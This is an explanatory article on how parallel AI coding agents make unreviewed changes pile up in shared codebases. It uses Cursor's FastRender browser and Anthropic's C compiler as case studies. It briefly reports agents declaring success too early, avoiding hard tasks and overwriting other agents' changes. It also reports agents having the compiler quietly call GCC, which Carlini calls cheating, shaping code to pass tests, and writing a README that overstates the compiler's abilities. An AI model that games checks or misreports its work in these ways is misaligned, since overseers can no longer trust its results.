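# Codebase sprawl from parallel AI coding agents: how unreviewed changes accumulate and when they become hard to undo

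## How coding agents change a shared codebase, and how a change is undone

Codebase sprawl occurs when duplicated, inconsistent or unexplained code accumulates faster than anyone checks or removes it. Human programmers have always produced some sprawl, but coding agents can produce far more. A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges its task done. Developers now run parallel agents, meaning several and sometimes hundreds of agents working on the same codebase during the same period. People rarely have time to read everything these agents write, so some of it enters the shared code as unreviewed changes, which are merged without any person reading them. If another agent checked such a change, it is called agent-reviewed, but there may still be nobody who can explain it.

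Much of the public information about how coding agents change shared codebases, including the figures on scale, comes from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the share of Google's new code that was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn.

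Anthropic and Google each report their own figures, which measure different things, and none of the figures shows what share of the code nobody read. In its filing, Anthropic does not define "contribution" and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Its earlier figure of more than 80% for May, in *When AI builds itself*, is narrower because it covers only lines merged to production. Google's Sundar Pichai did not define his measure. In October he called the number "like meaningless" because AI by then influenced every part of the code that the company touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

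### From task to merge

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants printable invoices. The shop keeps its code in Git, the most widely used version control system, which records a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved state of the files, with a short message and a pointer to the commit before it. A branch is a named line of commits, and one branch, usually called main, holds the version that everyone shares. Merging a branch means combining its changes with main.

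A developer types a task into a harness, the program that gives agents tasks, tools and rules and collects their work. The harness opens a new branch for the agent and puts the files in a separate folder, called a worktree in Git. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, a help page for its Codex agent, explains that each worktree has its own copy of every file but shares one record of commits and branches with the others. Without separate folders, agents overwrite each other's work. In an example from a Panaversity course text, two sessions work in the same folder. One adds a check on line 47 of a file, the other rewrites lines 30 to 60, and the check disappears without warning.

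A worktree does not fully isolate an agent from the main folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks direct edits to the main folder from inside a worktree, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these checks do not track which files a shell command writes. An ordinary copy command can still change the main folder unless other permission settings forbid it. The agent's copy of the code can also be out of date. By default, Claude Code starts a worktree from the project's shared default branch, but it downloads the newest version only if nobody has done so in the last 24 hours. An agent can so begin on a version that is most of a day old, and its branch lacks any changes merged since then until someone updates it.

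The agent then writes the invoice code and some tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. When the tests pass, the agent commits its work and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before the merge. On GitHub, the largest platform for shared code and a seller of coding agents, the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* reported these figures from GitHub's annual survey. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

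The change then goes through continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed or merged change. Many projects add merge gates, rules that block a change from the main version until set checks pass. A gate can require passing tests, a person's approval, or both. A human reviewer, if there is one, reads the added and removed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. A developer or the harness then merges the branch.

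If nobody reads a change, tests are the main check on it, and they cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a conference talk about running several agents at once, Osmani (2026) warned that a test suite can pass without catching regressions, where a later change breaks something that used to work. He added that agents can write technically valid tests that miss the cases that matter. Osmani is not an opponent of coding agents, since by November he was on Anthropic's technical staff, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

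### How parallel agents differ from a human team

All of these steps existed before coding agents. Human teams also work on separate branches and merge code that breaks other code. But a developer who changed the price calculation on Monday still remembers it on Thursday and may mention it to colleagues.

An agent session normally starts with no memory of other sessions. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, is limited, so in a large codebase it may miss an important rule. Some developers also clear the context between tasks on purpose. In the "Ralph loop", which Osmani describes, an agent picks a task from a list, makes the change, runs the checks, commits if they pass, and then starts again with an empty context. This keeps confusion from one task out of the next. The commit history, a progress log, the task list and a file of standing instructions carry over. If no one wrote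 down why a function works as it does, the next session has to guess from the code. An agent that needs a date formatter and does not find the existing one will write another.

Harnesses can narrow this gap. Anthropic documents a way for sessions to send each other findings, and Osmani shows a team in which the agent that builds a search function tells the agent that builds the search page what format to expect. These messages work when the sender can tell who needs the information, so they help less when the code that will depend on a change does not exist yet.

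Agents also increase the amount of code produced. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. According to Business Standard, a later Anthropic filing gives an average for July to September of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of the jump from 8 to 45 may come from a change of measure, since the first figure describes lines merged by a typical engineer and the second an average volume of code "contributed". Quantity still matters for sprawl, because somebody may later have to read, test or remove each added line. Higher volume also makes small problems worse. Osmani notes that a test that fails at random, an annoyance to one developer, can hold up forty agents at once.

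A change can be merged without anyone reading it. A human author at least knows what they wrote, but once an agent's session ends, nobody knows what it wrote unless a person has read the result. Agents can also review changes. Osmani recommends running a review agent after every finished task, though he still wants a person to review the pull request before the merge. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimated from its own records that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and so would have missed about two thirds. Human reviewers miss bugs too, and their review capacity, the number of changes the available people can read properly in a given time, does not grow with the number of agents.

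### Two changes that fit together on paper

When Git merges two branches, it compares each with the version they both started from. If only one branch changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both changed the same lines in different ways, Git stops and marks the lines as a textual conflict for someone to resolve. This takes time, but the conflict is visible and must be resolved before the merge can reach the main version.

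Git compares text without checking what it means. Two changes can therefore merge without a merge conflict and still produce wrong behaviour together, which is called a semantic conflict. In the shop, for example, the function `price()` returns an amount in euros, so it returns 20 for a mug. The price agent is assigned to remove rounding errors. It changes `price()` to return cents, a common fix, then searches its copy of the code for every use of the function and updates the basket and the checkout. Meanwhile, the invoice agent, which started from the same version, adds a new file that calls `price()` and prints the result after a euro sign.

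| Version of the code | `price()` for the mug | Invoice shows | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 20 | no invoice yet | pass |
| Price agent's branch | 2000 | no invoice yet | pass |
| Invoice agent's branch | 20 | €20 | pass |
| Main after both merges | 2000 | €2,000 | pass |

Each agent did its task correctly on the copy it had. The price agent could not update the invoice code because its copy didn't contain any. The branches change different files, so Git reports no conflict, but every invoice is now wrong by a factor of 100.

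The tests in the last row pass because the invoice test uses a fixed 20 instead of calling the real `price()`, as programmers often do to keep tests fast and independent of each other. If the test called the real function, CI could have caught the fault, but only when run on the combined code. Separate runs on the two branches would still have passed. A stricter design would also help, such as making cents and euros different data types so that the program fails to build if someone mixes them up.

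The usual advice to developers prevents most textual conflicts. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* recommends splitting the work into tasks that touch different files, and running tasks that share files one after another in a single session. The price agent and the invoice agent followed this advice exactly, but their conflict was not textual.

When *n* branches are open at once, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of them could clash. With one branch each, five agents produce 10 pairs and a hundred produce 4,950. Most pairs are unrelated, and dividing the tasks well reduces the number that are related. But no person can check thousands of pairs by hand, and a test for a particular clash exists only if someone foresaw it.

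### Restore, revert and repair

Suppose the shop merges the price agent's change into main on Monday and the invoice agent's on Tuesday. On Friday a customer asks why her mug cost €2,000. By then developers and agents have merged forty more changes. One introduced a voucher that subtracts 500 from the price, which is right if the price is in cents and the voucher is worth €5. Customers have already received the wrong invoices, and changing the code can't recall them. The shop has three options for the code itself.

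Restoring means returning to a known-good version, a saved state of the code that somebody has shown to build and work. Monday evening's version would do, because prices were in cents and the invoice code that misread them did not exist yet. Git keeps old commits, so this is quick, and nobody has to understand the fault first. Someone does have to know which version was good, and passing tests are weak evidence of that, since they passed all week. Restoring also removes the invoice code and the forty later changes, nearly all of them harmless, until someone merges them again. If one of those changes altered the layout of the customer database, Monday's code may not be able to read Friday's data.

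Reverting removes one change and keeps the later ones. Git does this by adding a new commit that undoes the change. The shop could revert the invoice change, which is safe if nothing else uses the invoice code, but customers would then get no invoices. It could instead revert the switch to cents, which would correct the invoices immediately but make the voucher take €500 off a €20 mug. A revert therefore requires more knowledge than a restore. Someone has to find the responsible change, it has to be in its own commit, and later code must not have rewritten the same lines or come to rely on it. That last condition becomes harder to meet as changes accumulate.

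The word "rollback", which companies often use, can mean either operation. Pichai said in October that Google's engineers submitted 30% more changes, with a third fewer rollbacks, in the first four weeks after the launch of Argon, the company's new AI coding system. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* explains a rollback as the reversal of a submitted change, while Hindustan Times explains it as a return to an earlier version. The figures are Google's own and cover a short period. The rollback figure also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, like the shop's in the days before a customer complains.

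A repair fixes the fault with a new change. In this case, one line that divides the amount by 100 before the invoice prints is enough. The shop keeps the invoices, the voucher and the other changes. But someone has to understand what went wrong, including that the switch to cents was deliberate, and check for other code with the same mistaken assumption. Until the repair is ready, the shop either keeps sending wrong invoices or turns invoicing off.

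Another agent can do the repair, but the result depends on what it learns about the code. If it is told only that invoices are a hundred times too high, it might divide inside `price()` itself, and the checkout would then charge 20 cents for the mug. Or it might leave `price()` alone and add a new function, `price_in_euros()`, for the invoice. That fixes the invoice and the tests pass, but the shop then has two price functions and no note on which one the next agent should use.

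## Cursor's web browser: hundreds of agents on one branch

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, published an experiment in which hundreds of agents built a web browser. They all committed to the same branch, and nobody steered them while they worked. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, wanted a large task to test a harness on and never meant the browser for everyday use. A browser suited the test because it has detailed public specifications and a result anyone can look at. Cursor published the code as FastRender, so outsiders could check some of the company's claims.

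### Twenty agents and one lock

Lin began with a single agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5. He asked it to plan a browser engine, then repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole and often declared success far too early. He next had it list the major pieces of work and started separate agents on them by hand. They produced more code, but the results were hardly better because the agents couldn't exchange information. Lin then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely, and wrote a new harness.

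In the first multi-agent version, every agent had the same role. Each agent read a shared file listing who was doing what, then claimed a task and recorded the claim there. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, the harness used a lock, which lets only one agent at a time change the file. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and some edited the file without it. More prompting did not help them use the lock correctly.

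Even when the agents used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting for it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's first post on the experiment, Lin wrote that twenty agents got as much done as two or three would have. In the follow-up, he put it at one to three. Waiting for the lock can explain such a drop, because if each agent needs it for a third of its working time, the group can never do more than three agents' work.

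Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method used in databases. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, and the agents waited less. But the agents still picked small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, so the code kept changing for long periods without progress. Lin blames the agents' equal roles, which left no agent responsible for a difficult feature from start to finish.

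### Planners and workers

The next version had four roles. A planner wrote out the approach, and an executor took charge of the plan and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge agent decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, because each worker could concentrate on one task while the executor kept track of the whole. But each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also too rigid, so when agents discovered a new problem, some carried on in the wrong direction until the next round.

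Lin therefore dropped the judge and merged the planner into the executor, so that one agent could revise the plan continuously. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the work was done. It began to pause at random, do the coding itself and declare the work done too early, and it failed to merge workers' changes properly. Lin concluded that he had given it too many jobs at once.

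In his final design, which separates planning from coding, no agent has to follow what hundreds of others are doing. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can start subplanners of its own. Workers do the coding, each on its own copy of the repository and without contact with other workers. When a worker finishes, the harness sends its planner a report on the work, including any concerns and deviations from the task. The planner can then fetch the newest code and issue more tasks.

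The independent researcher Simon Willison watched the harness run during an interview with Lin. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) includes a screenshot showing nine planners and 111 active tasks just for CSS, the language that describes how a web page looks. Lin told him that most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners divided the work into parts that rarely overlapped.

Agents can also duplicate each other's work without editing the same lines, so no textual conflict arises. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, although other agents were already building one in the same repository. As Lin recalled, the agent explained that it needed to get on with its own task and that QuickJS could be removed once the other engine was finished, which is a choice a human programmer might well make too.

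An earlier form of this design also had an integrator, an agent that every worker's change had to pass through. It was meant to check quality across the whole project and keep the workers from all merging at once. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits an hour, Cursor's reported peak, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each commit. Lin tried different prompts and then removed the integrator. His first post explains that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Neither post compares the quality of the code before and after. In the final design as Lin describes it, no separate agent reviews a change before it reaches the shared branch.

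### How much the agents wrote

Cursor executives have given different figures for the project. Chief executive Michael Truell wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Chief operating officer Jordan Topoleski spoke of 1.3 million lines in six days, according to *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026).

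| | Lin's posts | Lin to Willison | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | hundreds | about 2,000, with about 300 per machine | hundreds (Goldman) |
| Commits per hour at peak | about 1,000 | "thousands" | not given |
| Lines of code | over 1 million | not given | 1.3 million (Topoleski); 3.16 million in the whole repository (Buntz) |
| Longest run | about a week | about a week, in a project of about three weeks | six days (Topoleski); a week (Truell) |

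Several of these figures can be true at once. Cursor split the browser into multiple work streams and ran each in a separate harness on its own machine, so "hundreds" may be the number of agents on one machine and 2,000 the total across all of them. The two commit rates may differ for the same reason, though Lin doesn't explain the difference. The count of 3.16 million lines includes outside libraries copied into the repository, test files and the agents' notes. Truell's phrase "without human intervention" applies to a single run, since Lin changed the instructions between runs.

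The peak rate of 1,000 commits an hour is also much higher than the average. A full week at that rate would have produced 168,000 commits, but the repository had nearly 30,000 at the time of the interview. Even if all 30,000 came from that one week, the agents averaged about 180 an hour, or one every 20 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read the code properly.

### A branch that was allowed to break

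FastRender is written in Rust, a language whose compiler translates the code into a program and stops if it finds an error, which can be as small as a typo. When Lin required every commit to be fully correct, one such error could hold up the entire system. Many workers left their own tasks to fix it at the same time and got in each other's way.

Lin therefore dropped the requirement and let workers commit code with errors, on the assumption that another agent would soon fix them. He writes that the error rate stayed "small and constant" under this rule. He told Willison that the errors, such as a syntax mistake or a changed interface, disappeared after a few commits. Anthropic instead made the tests stricter in its C compiler project.

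Based on the project, Lin suggests that a system like this needs a separate "green" branch (programmers call code green when it passes its checks). An agent would regularly copy the current code there and fix what was still broken before a release. The branch would provide versions known to work, which the shared branch no longer guarantees. Lin doesn't claim that FastRender had one.

His posts contain no error counts, so nobody outside Cursor can check the claim directly. A branch can also have a constant number of errors and almost never compile. Suppose one commit in ten introduces an error, and agents fix each error thirty commits later. On average, 0.1 × 30 = 3 errors are open at any moment, and that average does not grow. If the errors arrive independently and at random, the chance that a version has no open errors, and therefore compiles, is e⁻³, or about 5%. For the same reason, Lin's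 remark that the code was "like 99% compilable", which Buntz quotes, is little evidence of whether anyone could run the browser.

The compiler also misses many faults, so a steady count of compiler errors leaves them out. Lin reports that agents sometimes wrote code that leaked memory or got stuck because two parts of the program were waiting for each other. He writes that people would have noticed these problems but the agents often did not, and the project needed extra tools to monitor the running programs.

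### Could anyone build it?

Two days after Cursor's first post, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser, and the compiler stopped with 34 errors and 94 warnings. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Recent pull requests had been merged into the main branch even though CI was failing. Cursor had also not named a working version, so nobody could reproduce the browser shown in its video.

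The result is compatible with Lin's claim about a small error rate. In over a million lines, 34 errors are few, and some may share a cause, because one changed function can break every piece of code that calls it. But the check shows that either new errors appeared at least as fast as agents fixed old ones, or some errors lasted much longer than "a few commits". In both cases, there was no recent working version to restore. Finding a faulty change would also have been harder, because the usual method requires building older versions and testing each one until the fault disappears.

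But 100 commits cover only a short stretch of this project. The agents made that many in six minutes at their peak rate, and in a little over half an hour at 180 an hour. embedding-shapes suspected that the browser had never built at all, but the check covered too few commits to show that. The suspicion also fits poorly with Lin's account of the earlier work, in which agents needed a running program to compare screenshots of rendered pages with reference images.

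Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on the programming forum Hacker News that the harness could leave the repository incomplete for a while but did converge, and that the post had appeared during an incomplete phase. He had since merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build and CI. In another reply, he added that the failing CI test had not been a standard check.

On 19 January, Willison (2026) followed the new build instructions on a Mac and got a working browser window. He describes it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post that borrows its title from Cursor's. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly correct, but the tab name was garbled, a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button, and his blog had stray quotation marks. He still found the result very impressive.

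The branch therefore went from at least 34 errors to a usable program within days, but it's unclear who fixed it. One forum user asked Lin whether an agent had fixed the build by itself, he had directed it to, or a person had done the work. Lin did not reply in the thread. Others found that Cursor's agent had made at least one of the fixing commits, and that the recent commits came from several user names. If the agents fixed the build unaided, the episode supports Lin's claim that the system converges; otherwise, it shows only that the errors were fixable.

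embedding-shapes went on to build a browser with a single agent. It took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, with no outside Rust libraries, as Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported. He put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines. The small browser displays basic pages and was not meant to match everything FastRender attempts, so the line counts are no measure of efficiency. Still, they show how little code a legible web page requires.

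### An unfit design and a broken repository

Nothing lists the faults in a design the way a compiler lists the errors that stop a build. Lin first asked for a simple browser without JavaScript, and the agents produced an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. He calls this a failure of the initial specification. The harness made the failure worse because, as Lin told Willison, nobody could correct the agents during a run, only stop it.

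In the same forum thread, Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, criticised the design of the public code. He wrote that the rendering loop did not follow the web specifications and called the whole "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. By contrast, he said he could immediately find his way around Ladybird, another browser project he had not worked on. This is one expert's reading, but if the code is as hard to follow as he suggests, it would also be hard to repair.

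Software Improvement Group, a company that rates software quality, made a broader assessment. According to Buntz, it gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems it compares, and 2.1 for architecture. The company still called the project impressive. If the ratings cover all 3.16 million lines, they also reflect code that the agents copied from elsewhere.

Lin's best evidence for recovery comes from a later run, for which he had rewritten the instructions to list forbidden libraries. During the run, the agents split the browser from one large block of code into many crates (Rust packages). This left the repository badly broken, but according to Lin the agents got it working again in a few days. Afterwards they spent much less time waiting for the compiler, and their throughput rose severalfold.

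The agents repaired the code instead of restoring an older version. If Lin's account is right, a very large number of build errors doesn't by itself make a codebase unrecoverable. But the conditions were favourable, because the compiler could detect much of the remaining damage and no customers needed a working browser in the meantime. Lin doesn't say how many errors there were, what he means by "working", or whether the new structure fixed the unfit architecture or only made the code compile again.

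Cursor was more careful with code that its customers use. In a separate experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving part of Cursor's own editor from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The change was passing CI, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

### The old harness with newer models

In July 2026 Cursor tested the browser harness against a redesigned one. Both had to build a version of SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, without the original source code or internet access. Cursor then graded the results on a large set of database queries that the agents had never seen. The agents ran on newer models than those used for the browser. One of these models, Grok 4.5, comes from SpaceX's corporate group, which also includes Cursor.

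Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the old harness, running Grok 4.5, made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 34 times the hourly peak of the browser project. The agents caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and the conflict rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. In the worst file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. The code grew to 54 crates, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. The redesigned harness made about one seventieth as many commits over the same period. It had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and settled on nine crates early.

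The old harness had "minimal conflicts" in January, but not on a different task with a faster stream of commits. Lin also revised two of his earlier judgements. In January he said workers could handle conflicts themselves, but in July he wrote that they were bad at it and tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. He had told Willison that errors were not accumulating, but now wrote that they do in long runs with many agents. He may mean build errors in the earlier statement and mistaken design decisions in the later one, since he warns of small mistakes becoming "foundational".

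The redesign restored some of the control Cursor lost when it removed the integrator, without sending every change through one agent. A neutral agent resolves conflicts between workers, and several review agents check the work, each with different information. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent splits it up. Planners also have to make sure that no design question gets decided in two parts of the project. Lin suspects that the review agents contributed a lot, but Cursor made all these changes at once, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered.

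Every configuration of the new harness eventually passed the whole test suite. The old one sometimes did too, but with far more code. When Anthropic's Fable 5 planned and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 wrote the code, both harnesses reached 100%, the old one with 64,305 lines and the new one with 9,908. The test scores didn't show that the old harness had left people with more than six times as much code to understand and maintain.

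Even in the new harness, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol went into "runaway spirals" that no other model produced. Cursor had wanted to include it but lacked time to adjust the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. Cursor has published the database that Opus 4.8 wrote in a separate run. Lin thought the code looked great at first glance, but Cursor had not analysed it closely, and he invited readers to do so.

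## Anthropic's C compiler: sixteen agents and a test suite

Cursor let its agents commit broken code and relied on later agents to fix it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, relied on tests when he had 16 agents write a compiler for the programming language C, an experiment he described in February 2026. He tightened the checks when the agents began to break working code. He wanted the compiler to handle the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is difficult because one mistranslated line can stop the machine from starting.

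*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library. The agents generated 140 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, or 1,400 for every line of the compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten or fifteen tokens, so most of the output must have been other things, such as reasoning, commands and code that agents later replaced.

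The repository, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, has 3,982 commits, some probably made after Carlini's post. Even if all of them were made within the two weeks, the agents would have averaged only 12 an hour, compared with up to 180 in Cursor's browser project. But nobody reviewed the changes as they came in. A person wrote one paragraph of the README, the repository's introductory file, and Claude wrote the rest. That paragraph says that a human supplied test cases but never gave Claude feedback on code quality. It also advises readers not to use the compiler, because nobody has validated any of it for correctness.

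### A loop and a folder of lock files

Carlini's harness was a short script, much like the Ralph loop, that restarted Claude Code with the same prompt whenever a session ended. Each session ran in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the repository. The loop had no end condition, but one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by killing every process of the type that ran it.

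An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder as a lock. Git rejects an upload that doesn't build on the newest shared version, so when two agents claimed the same task, the slower one had to fetch the other's lock file and choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the lock. Carlini's agents had to work around each other's locks only when they chose the same task, whereas Cursor's early agents had queued for a single lock on one shared list.

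Each lock reserved only a task, though, so agents working on different tasks could still need to change the same code. Carlini writes that merge conflicts were frequent and that Claude could handle them, but he gives no figures. Cursor's Wilson Lin later withdrew a similar judgement about his own agents.

No agent planned or assigned the work. Each one usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Cursor's agents had avoided difficult work under a similar arrangement, but Carlini's had a large supply of compiler tests, and each failing test was a small, well-defined task. He put most of his effort into these tests and how agents received the results. Test runs printed only a few lines, to avoid filling an agent's context window, and put each error and its cause on one line so that a simple text search would find it. Agents also had instructions to keep README and progress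 files up to date for later sessions.

Claude would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its change had broken any of those tests, while other agents got different samples. But an agent that broke a single test had a 90% chance of missing it with a 10% sample.

### Features that broke other features

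Near the end of the project, Claude frequently broke existing functions when it added new ones. Carlini added a CI pipeline and stricter enforcement so that new commits could not break existing code. He doesn't explain why the regressions increased. The fast mode may have contributed, and each change to a larger compiler can also break more code.

Stricter CI keeps a detected regression out of the shared version, but it doesn't help the agent find a change that works. If every attempt at a new feature breaks an old one, the shared version keeps working but development stops. Carlini writes that during his last attempts to improve the compiler, new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality", so something like this may have happened. He doesn't say whether CI caught those breakages before they reached the shared version.

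### Sixteen agents and one bug

While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source project, such as SQLite or the programming language Lua. The agents could not divide the work of compiling the Linux kernel this way. Each one ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

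Carlini solved this with GCC, a C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. Compilers translate each of a kernel's many files separately before another program links them, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. His new test harness compiled the large majority of files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had translated. If it failed, the harness switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again.

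Suppose an agent compiles 64 files with the new compiler, one of them comes out wrong, and the kernel fails. The agent then recompiles 32 of them with GCC. If the kernel now works, the bad file is one of those 32; if not, it is one of the others. Six such builds narrow the 64 files to one. Other agents start from different random selections and will probably find different bugs, so they can again work in parallel.

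The method is weaker when two files work separately but fail together. If the agent switches one of them back to GCC, the kernel works, and that file alone appears to be at fault. Random selections also rarely include both files. If the new compiler handles 10% of the files, it gets both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time. Carlini still had to search for these pairs with delta debugging, which shrinks a failing combination step by step until removing anything more would make the failure disappear.

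The agents could use GCC to reliably identify which file was wrong, which they could not do with their own tests alone. Most new software has no finished equivalent to compare with. A successful kernel start is also evidence only about the code that ran during the test.

### An agent for duplicate code

Carlini's agents also reimplemented existing functions, which the lock files could not prevent. He therefore had one agent find and merge duplicate code. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the programs it produced, and the documentation. Another reviewed the design as an experienced Rust developer might and restructured the code accordingly.

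He doesn't report how many duplicates the agent found or whether it kept up with the other agents. Merging duplicates is also risky, because two similar functions may differ for a reason nobody recorded. The documentation agent could reduce that risk. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) notes a detailed README in each of the 32 source directories, but according to the human-written paragraph in the main README, the documentation may contain false claims.

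Some unnecessary code is unique, so an agent that looks for duplicates would have no reason to remove it. For example, the compiler calculates constant expressions in advance, as most compilers do, but it includes decimal numbers, which Shape of Code considers rarely worthwhile. The extra code has little benefit and could contain errors.

### What Carlini could not fix

The finished compiler built a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a difficult one from GCC.

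Carlini also reports that the compiler could not build some projects, and that the programs it produced ran less efficiently with every optimisation on than GCC's did with none. He rated the compiler's Rust code as reasonable but nowhere near expert quality. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video.

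An x86 computer starts in 16-bit mode, and the kernel's first code has to run in that mode and fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for this stage by adding extra bytes to its usual instructions, but the result exceeded 60 kilobytes. The agents had the compiler call GCC for this stage instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. He tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, and he concluded that it had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do.

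At least one of these faults has since been fixed. According to the repository's README, the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default, and PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests with them. Opus 4.6 wrote these parts too, so the earlier faults were not a fixed limit of the model. But Claude also wrote the README's account of what the compiler can do, which calls it a drop-in replacement for GCC. Carlini's post says it is not one yet. GCC is now optional for the 16-bit code, but the README doesn't say whether the compiler's own version fits the size limit.

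### The code, the model or the tests

Carlini blamed the model, but an unsuitable codebase or incomplete tests could also explain why work stalled. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls it a "competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. The first major commit already contained the basic architecture, and the agents kept to it. Compiler design is well documented, and Lattner is sure that Claude's training data included the code of GCC and LLVM. This may explain how 16 agents followed one design without a planner, and it makes the result a poor guide to projects without a standard design.

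Lattner's main criticism was that several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, where a human would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its test suite and thought the project's list of reported bugs confirmed this. Anthropic's README includes a limitation that fits his description, although he may not have had it in mind. In C, `_Atomic` marks a variable that several parts of a program can safely change at the same time. Claude's compiler accepts the keyword but treats the variable like any other. A program that uses it will compile and pass simple tests, but may fail when two parts change the variable at once.

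John Regehr (2026), whose research group developed two tools that test compilers with random programs, examined how close the compiler was to handling code its developers had not chosen. Others had earlier found that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from the other, YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, reduced each failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex use it to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about as many from Csmith. If the programs are independent samples, the remaining error rate for each tool's programs is very likely below 2 in 100,000.

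The codebase could therefore still be repaired, at least for the parts of C that these tools cover. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had built a compiler that could never handle C in general. His result also suggests that these bugs had most likely survived because the tests missed them, since the compiler became reliable on random programs once somebody supplied failing ones. The bugs do partly support Lattner's criticism. Four of the 11 fixes were to a single optimisation, which replaces 64-bit calculations with 32-bit ones. Each fix handled a different case in which the replacement was unsafe, although one general rule might have covered all four.

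But Regehr changed the model as well as the tests, so his work doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could have made the same repairs. He doesn't report rebuilding the kernel afterwards, and he didn't examine the quality of the fixes because he didn't want to understand a compiler that nobody had written by hand. He also didn't work on the slow output or the 16-bit problem.

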